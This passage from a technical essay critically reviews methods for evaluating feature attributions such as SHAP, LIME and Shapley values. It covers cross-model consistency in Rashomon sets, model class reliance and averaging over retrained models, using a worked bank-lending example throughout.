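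A smaller model shows how this happens. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe one with two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. For the input (1, 1), only the first feature is relevant. SHAP starts from these average outputs:

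| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature is the relevant one, but its SHAP score is 0. Adding it at the start raises the average by 0.25, and adding it after the second feature lowers the average by 0.25, so the two effects cancel. The second feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, so its score is 0.25.

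Such cases also occur in larger models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but does not establish how common such functions are. Létoffé and colleagues add examples with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output can change only at a limited rate.

One reply is that the scores correctly measure something else. They divide up the 0.25 by which this output exceeds the average, and the second feature does affect that average. The usual axioms also allow this. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states that a feature must get zero if it has no impact on the model's output, and here the second feature has an impact whenever the first is 0. This reply supports the calculation, but it doesn't help a reader who takes a score of 0 to mean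 "did not matter", as happened in the clinical trial study.

Molnar defends imperfect methods more generally in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He opposes "explainability perfectionism", which in its extreme form rejects explanation methods because nobody has perfectly defined what they target. He accepts such criticisms mainly as guidance for research. His position is reasonable for an analyst who uses SHAP to look for bugs and then checks what turns up, but less reassuring for someone who acts on the ranking alone.

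The critics themselves have since narrowed their complaint. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the choice of *v*(*S*) rather than Shapley values as such. A baseline of zero would not fix the small example, since it gives the relevant feature 0.5 and the irrelevant one 1. The corrected scores use a different function:

*v*(*S*) = 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

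The ordinary Shapley formula then gives (1, 0), and in general a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

For model A, the corrected scores depend on what counts as the same prediction. If the prediction is "lend", with a cut-off of 0.5, then either a job or a letter guarantees it, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The home had the highest original score but now scores 0, because the bank would lend to this applicant without it. If the prediction is the exact output of 0.9, the applicant needs the home and either of the other two, and the scores are (0.167, 0.167, 0.667). So the corrected scores also need a stated purpose. Their units also differ from those of the original scores, since a score of 0.5 now means that the feature completes the guarantee in half of the orders.

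Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, on the same samples. They measured the overlap between the two tools' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0 for handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises. Some disagreement is also inevitable because the two scores measure different things. They also want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The case for that is good where researchers interpreted the scores as relevance, but weaker where they used them only to divide up a difference among features.

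### Testing a weight's size and reporting its error

Infidelity tests the size of the weights as well as their order, but it also penalises correct Shapley values when features interact. An evaluator can avoid this by changing the model in a way that has a known effect on the weights. For example, the evaluator can add 0.1 to the model's score for every homeowner and explain the new model. The Shapley values of a sum of two models are the sums of their separate values, so with a baseline of zero, the weight on home ownership should rise by exactly 0.1 for a homeowner and the other weights should not change. This works for any model, even one whose formula is secret, as long as the evaluator adds the 0.1 on the same scale as the weights. The test checks whether the software calculates the stated measure correctly, but the evaluator still has to decide whether that measure answers the user's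 question.

Exact Shapley values require every subset of the features, and 30 features have about a billion. Most software therefore samples, which adds random error. With *m* randomly chosen orders,

standard error = (standard deviation of the feature's effect across orders) / √*m*

In model A, the job adds 0.5 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.25. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.025. The home scores only 0.05 more than the job and the letter, so in about 3.5 per cent of runs one of them would score higher than the home by chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 2,500 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse takes less computation here, because the job comes before the letter in exactly one of the two, so a single pair gives the exact answer.

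Gosiewska and Biecek propose reporting the range that contains the middle half of a feature's contributions across orders. This spread is useful, but unlike the standard error, which measures sampling error, it doesn't shrink as the evaluator samples more orders. The job's contributions will still range from 0 to 0.5, because the job's effect depends on the letter. A report should therefore give both the spread and the standard error, and label them.

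When two features are close in importance, the evaluator should calculate the standard error of their difference directly. The usual shortcut of combining their separate standard errors assumes that the two estimates are independent. In model A they are not, because every order that credits the job gives the letter nothing. After 100 orders, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, whereas the shortcut gives 0.035.

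Sampling the baseline adds another error. If the software draws 100 past applicants, the share without a job will typically be off by 4 percentage points from the true 20 per cent. The job's marginal weight of 0.05 then has a standard error of 0.01, a fifth of its size, and sampling more feature orders will not reduce it. For permutation importance, the evaluator should resample the test rows as well as repeat the shuffles, because repeated shuffles of the same rows do not capture the error from having a small test set. Refit importance needs several training runs with and without the feature, because the difference between two runs on identical data can be larger than the feature's importance.

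## Comparing explanations of models that predict alike

Suppose the bank trains several models on the same loan records and they all make the same lending decisions. Cross-model consistency is the degree to which those models also receive similar explanations. An evaluator can measure it in five steps:

1. Train several models on the same task and keep those whose error is close to the lowest.
2. Keep only the inputs for which the models make the same prediction.
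3. Explain those inputs with the same method, baseline, scale and sample size for every model.
4. Measure how well the explanations agree for each pair of models.
5. Explain one model several times and measure the agreement between the repeats in the same way. This gives the noise floor, the disagreement that the explanation method produces by itself.

### Choosing the models and inputs

The models that pass step 1 form a Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a stated margin of the best:

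*R* = {*f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + *ε*}

Here *L* is the error on held-out data, *f*₀ is the best model and *ε* is the margin. Nobody can list every neural network within the margin, so researchers train many models and keep those that fall within it. The models they keep may be less varied than they intended. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models of six kinds to predict Californian house prices, and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. Only 16 qualified, and all of them were boosted trees.

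Models with similar accuracy can make different predictions. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 20 per cent of inputs if they err on different inputs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained image classifiers that were all about 86 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. For up to half of the test images, at least two models in the Rashomon set predicted different classes. A typical pair disagreed less often, because this share grows with the number of models compared.

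The evaluator should compare scores as well as labels. If one model approves an applicant with a score of 0.55 and another with a score of 0.95, their Shapley values add up to different totals unless their baseline scores differ by the same amount.

### Measures of agreement

Each common measure ignores something that may matter.

| Measure | What it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* overlap | Share of the *k* largest weights that belong to the same features | Order within the top *k*, signs and sizes |
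| Sign agreement | Share of the top *k* features that both explanations include with the same sign | Order and sizes |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two complete rankings, from −1 to 1 | Sizes, and whether a swap is at the top or the bottom |
| Distance | Square root of the summed squared differences between weights | Changes of order among nearly equal weights |

For *n* features without ties, the rank correlation is

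*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / (*n*³ − *n*)

where *dᵢ* is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* illustrates what rankings lose with two linear models, one with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 and the other with 0.99 and 0.98. Any measure that uses only order and sign treats them as identical.

Some agreement also arises by chance. Two random top-three lists drawn from ten features overlap by 30 per cent on average. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) used Fleiss' kappa to correct for this when they compared models that explain a car's actions in traffic. For boosted trees, kappa was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features. But their version of kappa assumes that a random model would call each feature important half the time. If two models each picked one feature at random from 42, they would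 agree that at least 40 features were unimportant, and kappa would be about 0.91. A high kappa for a short list is therefore weak evidence of agreement beyond chance.

They also used Kendall's W, which summarises the agreement among *m* complete rankings in one number from 0 to 1. W was 0.32 for 100 boosted-tree models and 0.07 for 32 graph neural networks. An evaluator can convert W to the average rank correlation between pairs:

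average *ρ* = (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1)

This gives about 0.31 for the boosted trees and 0.04 for the networks, which is almost no agreement. The networks' W doubled to 0.14 when the researchers counted only correct predictions. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because W is higher by chance when few models remain, and W always equals 1 for a single model.

### When explanations should differ

For the applicant with a job, a letter and a home, the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) for models A and B and (0.5, 0, 0.3) for model C. The leave-one-out weights differ for all three models: (0, 0, 0.3) for A, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) for B and (0.5, 0, 0.3) for C.

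| Models | Weights | Same top feature | Rank correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Shapley | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | Leave-one-out | Yes | 1 | 0.35 |
| A and C | Shapley | No | 0 | 0.35 |
| A and C | Leave-one-out | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| B and C | Either | No | 0 | 0.35 |

Even with leave-one-out weights, the rank correlation does not distinguish A from B, because in both models the home ranks first and the other two features tie.

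Molnar cautions in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that high consistency is desirable only if the models rely on similar relationships. This caution applies to model C, which ignores the letter. Shapley values with conditional baselines are the same for all four small models, so they would score perfectly on consistency but hide this difference. An evaluator therefore needs evidence of what each model relies on, as well as a consistency score, to judge whether an explanation method is good.

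Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (free of ties). For example, models C and D fit the bank's records equally well, so training could produce either. A faithful ranking puts the job above the letter for C and below it for D, so it can change when the bank retrains. A ranking that never changes is wrong about one of the two models, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

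Whether A and B should count as the same model depends on which inputs matter. All four models differ only for applicants who have exactly one of the job and the letter, and no such applicant occurs. An evaluator reporting on last year's decisions can reasonably ignore such applicants, and must then treat all four models as the same. If the bank plans to stop asking for letters, the evaluator must include them and treat all four as different. Shapley values are consistent with neither treatment. They are the same for A and B because averaging over the orders in which features are added gives the same weights whether either feature is enough or each adds half.

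### Trees and linear models

Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP explanations from four kinds of tree-based model and logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only inputs for which all five models predicted the same label (68.3 per cent of test inputs on average). In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' explanations was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 for two tree-based models and 0.415 for a tree-based model and logistic regression.

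In 76.8 per cent of comparisons on 20 datasets, the models' top three features, which people read first, were not all the same. For one set of 200 people in the Adult census data, a boosted-tree model's explanations consistently emphasised marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's emphasised education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have reason to investigate only the logistic regression model, although both models made the same predictions.

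Some of this difference is real, because logistic regression cannot represent interactions between features unless someone adds them. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the study used an exact SHAP algorithm for the trees and a sampling algorithm for logistic regression, and checked repeated runs only for the exact one. When Thackshanaramana B used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap between the two averages was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear fits, but using two SHAP algorithms may also have contributed to the difference.

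A further experiment was meant to rule out training randomness. Boosted trees trained with different seeds had identical explanations, with a rank correlation of 1.000, while boosted trees and logistic regression averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana B concludes that training randomness explains none of the gap. However, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that boosted trees are deterministic unless training samples the rows or columns. The study used default settings, which sample neither, so the different seeds probably produced the same model.

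Its own results for neural networks show that models of the same kind can also differ. Pairs of neural networks had an average rank correlation of 0.552, only slightly above the 0.509 to 0.525 for pairs of models of different kinds.

### Three principles and the AXE test

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes three principles for tests of explanations. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply them to models that predict alike:

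- **Local contextualisation:** a test should not always favour the same explanation for every input.
- **Model relativism:** a test should favour different explanations for models that make similar predictions by different mechanisms.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** a model's behaviour away from real data should not affect the assessment of an explanation for a real input.

Their test, AXE, checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to recover the model's predictions from real records:

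1. For one input, keep the *n* features with the largest weights, ignoring signs.
2. Find the *k* records that are closest to the input on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for those neighbours to guess its prediction for the input.
4. Repeat this for every input, using each one's own explanation, and report the share of correct guesses.

The evaluator can also repeat the test for every *n* and report the area under the curve. AXE never runs the model on an invented input. In one example, a network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four methods gave conflicting explanations. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

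The main experiment used ten models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. The models based their predictions on race or gender for real records, but on a harmless feature, the foil, for the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so that the explanations would identify the foil instead. AXE gave scores of 0.955 to 1.000 to explanations that identified the protected feature and 0.680 to 0.765 to those that identified a foil, so it ranked the true explanation higher for all ten models. The prediction gap on important features failed to do this for three models, and the gap on unimportant features failed for seven.

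This is good evidence that AXE resists that deception, but the bank example shows several limits. Suppose the bank lends to applicants who score above 0.5 and the evaluator uses many neighbours. Explanations of model C that always rank the job first get an AXE score of 1, but so do explanations that always rank the letter first, even though C doesn't use the letter. An auditor could make the same mistake about race if another feature matched it closely.

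Explanations that always rank the home first score 0.8, although owning a home never changes the decision. Because 80 per cent of applicants have a job, most of the neighbours are approved whether or not they own a home, so the guess is always "lend". On the Communities and Crime dataset, explanations naming features that the deceptive models did not use scored 0.78 to 0.79. Common predictions may also explain this result, as may correlation with race. Shuffling the explanations among the inputs would give a useful reference score, but would not solve the problem of correlated features.

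AXE also conflicts with the principle of model relativism. It uses only a model's predictions on the dataset, where C and D make identical predictions, so any explanation gets the same score for both models even though they use different features. Rawal and colleagues present AXE as a way to distinguish models whose predictions differ, which is less than their principle requires. To distinguish C from D, the evaluator has to run them on unusual inputs or examine their internal steps.

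A high AXE score also may not hold for new data. If the deceptive models started receiving inputs like those LIME generates, they would use the foil, and an explanation naming it would be correct. Rawal and colleagues accept that explanations should change in that case, so an evaluator should repeat the test when the population changes.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when nobody knows a program's correct output. They write relations that state how a change in the input should affect the output, then look for violations. Spieker and colleagues wrote five such relations for explanations and tested them on the 16 house-price models and on 27 tree-based models of wine quality. The table gives the percentage of violations.

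| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Models with different top features each respond more to their own | 76 | 72 | 66 | too few cases |
| Features with almost no weight have almost no effect | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
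| Responses to the top two features are proportional to their weights | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

The explanations were much better at identifying an influential feature than at measuring its effect. The third relation is the most relevant to cross-model consistency. It requires one condition to hold for each model, so if each held half the time by chance, violations would occur 75 per cent of the time. The observed violation rates were close to that. Spieker and colleagues suggest that differences between explanations of models in a Rashomon set often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

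A violation does not prove this, however. The Shapley values rank the home first for model A and the job first for model C. C responds more to the job than A does, but both models respond equally to the home, so the pair violates the relation even though both attributions are correct. Spieker and colleagues also describe the score as comparing each model's responses to the two features. A and C pass that version, because A responds only to the home and C responds more to the job. Evaluators should state which version they used.

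SHAP gave the two models different top features in 10 to 12 per cent of cases, but LIME did so in only 3 per cent on the housing data and under 1 per cent on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether LIME's linear fits hide differences between the models or the models really depend on the same feature.

### Which part of training changes explanations most

Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness in neural network training: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units. They trained groups of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, and another group in which all three did. They then used four attribution methods to measure top-*k* overlap between networks that predicted the same class for the same input.

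On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between explanations most. Changing everything at once had a similar effect, while changing only the order or the dropout left the explanations more alike. An evaluator who keeps the initial weights fixed is therefore likely to underestimate how much explanations would change after ordinary retraining.

A large Rashomon set did not necessarily mean more varied explanations. On the tabular data, different initial weights usually produced the smallest sets, because the networks' accuracy varied more and fewer came close to the best. Yet the networks that did come close had the least similar explanations.

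The three sources of randomness differed less on two image datasets. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely with images, because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two random rankings share on average 10 per cent of their top tenth, regardless of the number of features, so the number of values cannot explain a higher average overlap. The image networks also differed in design from the tabular ones, so the study cannot separate the effects of design and data.

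### Telling a real difference from noise

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated differences between models from noise in the explanations by changing one random seed at a time. They explained the same trained model five times, each time filling in absent features from a different sample of 100 records. They also retrained the model with different seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. On datasets of 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling did. On two datasets of about 45,000 records, resampling changed them more, so someone comparing single runs there could easily mistake noise for a difference between models.

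The noise can change even the highest-ranked features. For one neural network that predicted credit problems, two SHAP runs gave different leading features 42.9 per cent of the time. Distance barely reflected such changes. Almost no comparisons exceeded the researchers' reference distance for random explanations, while up to 49 per cent exceeded the corresponding reference for the top three features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) shows that a ranking's stability depends on how far apart the weights are.

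The evaluator therefore needs to know how much each measure varies between runs on the same model. Suppose the software estimates Shapley values for model A from 100 random feature orders. The distance between two runs will typically be about 0.05, far less than the 0.35 between A and C. But the job and the letter have equal true weights, so chance decides which ranks higher in each run, and about half the time the rank correlation between the two runs will be only 0.5. So a rank correlation of 0.5 between A and another model would not be evidence of a difference.

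Reducing the noise is useful only if the explanation still explains the same thing. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background records as clusters made repeated runs much more alike. On one large dataset, however, the top features in 78 to 90 per cent of the resulting explanations differed from those obtained with the full background by more than the random reference.

To compare two models, the evaluator can explain the same input five times for each, with independent seeds. Each run appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test on them would overstate the evidence for a difference. The evaluator can instead regroup the ten runs into two sets of five in all 126 possible ways. If the true grouping separates the explanations more than any other, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126. For a claim about kinds of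 model, such as trees and linear models, the evaluator also has to retrain each kind several times and check that the new seeds produced different models.

A difference between explanations that is larger than the noise may still come from how the method combines effects, so the last check is to run the models on an input where the explanations imply different behaviour. The letter's Shapley value is 0.25 in model A and 0 in model C. An invented applicant with a letter and a home but no job scores 0.9 under A and 0.4 under C, which confirms that the letter affects the two models differently. The same applicant scores 0.65 under B, so A and B also behave differently even though their Shapley values are identical.

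## Comparing importance weights across many models

A bank that has trained a hundred good models may want to know how much a job, a letter or a home matters across all of them, instead of comparing the models two at a time. It first has to calculate every model's weights the same way, then choose whether to report one model's weights, their range across the models, the whole distribution or an average.

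### Making the weights comparable

Suppose an analyst explains model A with a baseline of zero and model C with a baseline of values from random past applicants. The job's Shapley value is 0.25 in A and 0.1 in C, so A seems to rely on the job more. With a baseline of zero for both, C's value is 0.5, twice A's. The evaluator should therefore use the same baseline for every model, including the same sample of applicants if the baseline is a sample.

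The models' outputs also have to be on the same scale. A weight of 0.5 is large on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale it only moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.62.

The models should also be compared on the same inputs. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. When each model had its own split into training and test patients, 162 pairs had an unstable order of importance, meaning that more than 10 per cent of models reversed it. With one fixed split, the number fell to 102. They attribute the drop to the test patients, but fixing the split also gave every model the same training patients, which may account for part of it.

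The evaluator should group features the same way in each model. If one model receives the job and the letter separately and another receives a single "employed" feature, the evaluator should remove the job and the letter together. Adding their separate weights can give a different result. In model A, their leave-one-out weights add up to 0, but removing both lowers the score by 0.5.

Some evaluators also divide each weight by the total to turn the weights into shares. This helps when models differ only in their units. For the applicant with all three features, the home's share is 37.5 per cent whether a model outputs a probability or the same probability as points out of 1,000.

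In other cases, shares hide differences between models or create apparent ones. If a model adds 0.05 to the score for a job and 0.03 for a home, the home's share is 37.5 per cent, the same as in model A, although its effect on the score is a tenth as large. If model A is retrained and adds 0.2 for a job but still 0.3 for a home, the home's share rises to 60 per cent even though its effect has not changed. Shares can also be absurd when weights have opposite signs. For example, weights of 0.5 and −0.45 add up to 0.05, so their shares are 1,000 and −900 per cent.

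Shapley values have the same problem, because their total also varies between models. An evaluator who reports each value as a share of the total should therefore report the total too.

### What to report

The table shows four ways to report the Shapley values of models A to D for the applicant who has all three features, using a baseline of zero.

| Report | Job | Letter | Home | Job and letter as a group |
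|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Range | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Distribution | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.3 in all | 0.5 in all |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A bank that uses model C to make decisions should report C's weights when it explains those decisions. But the weights are a poor guide to which facts predict repayment in general, because another analyst with the same records might have trained D and concluded that the letter matters and the job doesn't. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns of the same problem in science, where researchers can draw conflicting conclusions from identical data.

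The range shows that the records do not determine how to divide the 0.5 between the job and the letter. The last column shows that every model uses at least one of the two features, because removing both worsens performance by 0.5 in all four. A reader who looks only at the separate ranges could wrongly conclude that a good model might ignore both features, since both ranges start at 0.

The range also depends on which models the evaluator allows. The linear model 0.1 + 0.8*a* − 0.3*b* + 0.3*c* gives every real applicant the same score as models A to D, but its weights are 0.8 for the job and −0.3 for the letter. The evaluator could make the job's weight as large as they liked by making the letter's weight more negative. The range of 0 to 0.5 holds only if the bank rules out models in which a letter or a job counts against an applicant.

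### Model class reliance

A method for finding such ranges comes from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They start from permutation importance but use a ratio instead of a difference:

model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / original error

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error. The value is below 1 if scrambling the feature reduces the error, which may happen, for example, when the model treats a bad sign as a good one.

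Model class reliance consists of the lowest and highest values of this ratio across the Rashomon set, which is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. The reference can be the best model or a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging injury severity.

The bank's models are an example of how the range works. As before, 80 per cent of applicants have both a job and a letter, 20 per cent own a home, independently of whether they have a job and a letter, and the scores equal the true probabilities of repayment. Every model then has a mean squared error of 0.192, which is above zero because nobody can predict perfectly who will repay.

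| Scrambled | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 1 | 1 to 1.42 |
| Letter | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.42 | 1 to 1.42 |
| Home | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Job and letter together | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

Scrambling the job and the letter together gives each applicant both values from one other applicant. Every good model relies on the pair to the same degree, but reliance on either one alone varies across models from none to the full amount.

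These ratios are hard to compare between datasets because they depend on how predictable the outcome is. Scrambling the pair adds 0.08 to the error. If the original error were 0.02 instead of 0.192, the same addition would give a ratio of 5.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among people who match on all the other features. It measures how much a model relies on information in that feature that the others don't contain. In the bank's records, applicants with the same letter value also have the same job value, so this scrambling changes nothing and the conditional reliance on the job is 1 for all four models. This version never creates an impossible applicant, but when there are many features, few people may match on all the others.

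Fisher and colleagues developed the method partly to study COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, but they had its scores for people in Broward County's criminal records. They asked how much a flexible model could rely on race and sex while still predicting those scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores, though COMPAS could still rely on race to a lesser degree.

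Their conclusion also assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Such an assumption could fail. For example, if an auditor's class contained only the bank's models A and B, the range for the letter would be 1.10 to 1.21, which excludes both C, at 1, and D, at 1.42.

Finding the lowest and highest values is computationally demanding because the evaluator has to search the whole class of models. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and some flexible regression models, but leave the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. If someone trains fifty networks and reports the lowest and highest reliance among them, the range for the whole class may be wider.

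### The Rashomon importance distribution

The range can change with small changes to the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) made 500 bootstrap resamples of a dataset of 124 observations, each by drawing 124 observations with replacement. The number of good models varied from ten in one resample to more than ten thousand in another. They measured importance as a difference in error, so 0 means that a model does not rely on the feature. For one feature, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher would conclude from the first resample that good models can do without the feature, but from the second that they all need it.

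Their remedy combines the resamples into one distribution:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample of the data.
2. Find every good model for that resample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each of those models.
4. For each possible value *k*, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most *k*.
5. Repeat with new resamples and average the shares.

The result gives a typical importance and a spread, whereas model class reliance gives only the two extremes. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. Models that are good in many resamples count more, which favours models that do not depend on a few particular observations.

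Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known formulas for the outcomes. It separated relevant from irrelevant features without error, but so did four of the simpler methods. It was better at measuring how important each feature was. The researchers calculated an interval for each feature's importance from one dataset, then checked whether it contained the feature's importance in the true formula on 500 new datasets. The intervals did so 95 per cent of the time. Each competing method almost always missed the true value for at least one feature.

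The intervals were also more repeatable. On noisy data, intervals from independent datasets had a median overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was below 0.55 for model class reliance and for a method that plots feature importance in every good model of a single dataset.

In their main application, Donnelly and colleagues looked for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4 per cent of the distribution. Model class reliance would have been inconclusive, since its range included 0 in 96.2 per cent of resamples. Donnelly and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, because the good models making up the other 21.6 per cent of the distribution did not benefit from it. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling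 cells cannot measure how much the result would vary between people.

A distribution over models depends on how the evaluator counts the models, so it does not give the probability that a feature matters in the world. Suppose a list of good decision trees contains ten trees that make the same predictions as model C and one tree for each of A, B and D. If every tree counts equally, the average Shapley value is 0.42 for the job and 0.08 for the letter, although the records give no evidence that either matters more. Resampling would not correct this, because the job and the letter have the same values in every resample.

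The method also needs a complete list of good models. When Donnelly and colleagues published the method, researchers could produce such a list only for decision trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models.

### Why no single ranking fits every good model

Readers often want a single ranking of features instead of a range or a distribution. Caraker and colleagues proved that no single ranking can be faithful to every good model, stable and complete (free of ties) all at once. The proof needs only two good models that rank some pair of features in opposite orders, as C and D rank the job and the letter, and the features need not be correlated.

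Opposite rankings are common when features are interchangeable. If swapping the job and the letter leaves the data unchanged, then swapping these two inputs in a good model gives another model with the same error and the two weights exchanged. Models C and D are such a pair. Models A and B give the two features equal weights, so swapping them changes nothing. If training always produced A or B, the theorem would not apply.

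Two features can be correlated and still keep the same order of importance across models. Caraker and colleagues checked 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US lending company, and found three pairs of features with correlations between 0.50 and 0.86. None changed order between models, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. But in a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed 48 per cent of the time.

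Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each dataset and compared how the models ranked the features in each pair with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any such pair, at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

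They call 68 per cent a lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But the survey can also overcount unstable datasets, because a single pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable. If each model has a 5 per cent chance of reversing a pair, 3 or more of 20 models will reverse it about 7.5 per cent of the time. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79 per cent chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. Datasets with many features have many more pairs, which may explain part of their higher rate of instability.

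### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy, called DASH, that gives up completeness. They train at least 25 models with different random seeds, calculate each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and average the results over the models. They treat features whose averages are too close to separate as tied.

On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data for a single model made no difference, because the changes came from retraining.

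The average weights of interchangeable features are rarely exactly equal. If a bank trains 25 models and gets 13 copies of C and 12 of D, the job averages 0.26 and the letter 0.24. Another 25 models could easily reverse the order, so the bank needs a test to decide whether the difference is due to chance.

Averaging over 25 models is not always enough. If the average gap between two features' weights is Δ and the gap's standard deviation across models is *σ*, keeping the risk that the averages reverse the features' order to 5 per cent takes about 2.71*σ*²/Δ² models. For the two measurements of tumour size, Caraker and colleagues put this at about 120. With averages over 25 models, they found the order reversed 29.8 per cent of the time. They report no reversals with 50 models, although their formula predicts them about 14 per cent of the time. They had trained only 50 models, so they probably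 found no reversals because they used the same 50 every time.

The average weights may also match no model in use. If half the models are C and half are D, the average weights are (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), which are wrong for both. A bank that used C but reported these averages would say that the letter counts as much as the job, although C ignores the letter.

This matters for credit-denial notices, which must name factors that the lender actually considered or scored. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants would get different main reasons from different models. They recommend the average as a defensible basis for the notices. But an applicant rejected by model C needs to know what C did, and C's reason is not wrong just because D's would have been different. Averaging is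 better suited to questions about models in general, such as which facts tend to predict repayment. Caraker and colleagues make this distinction elsewhere, and suggest reporting a single model's weights, with a warning, when someone needs to debug it.

### What a significant difference means

To decide whether two features deserve different ranks, Caraker and colleagues calculate the gap between their weights in each of *M* models and compute

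*Z* = |mean gap| / (standard deviation of the gaps / √*M*)

They treat the order as reliable if *Z* is at least 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suppose the job's weight exceeds the letter's by 0.02 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across models. With 25 models, *Z* = 0.02/(0.1/5) = 1, so the features tie. With 400 models and the same mean and standard deviation, *Z* = 0.02/(0.1/20) = 4, and the job ranks first.

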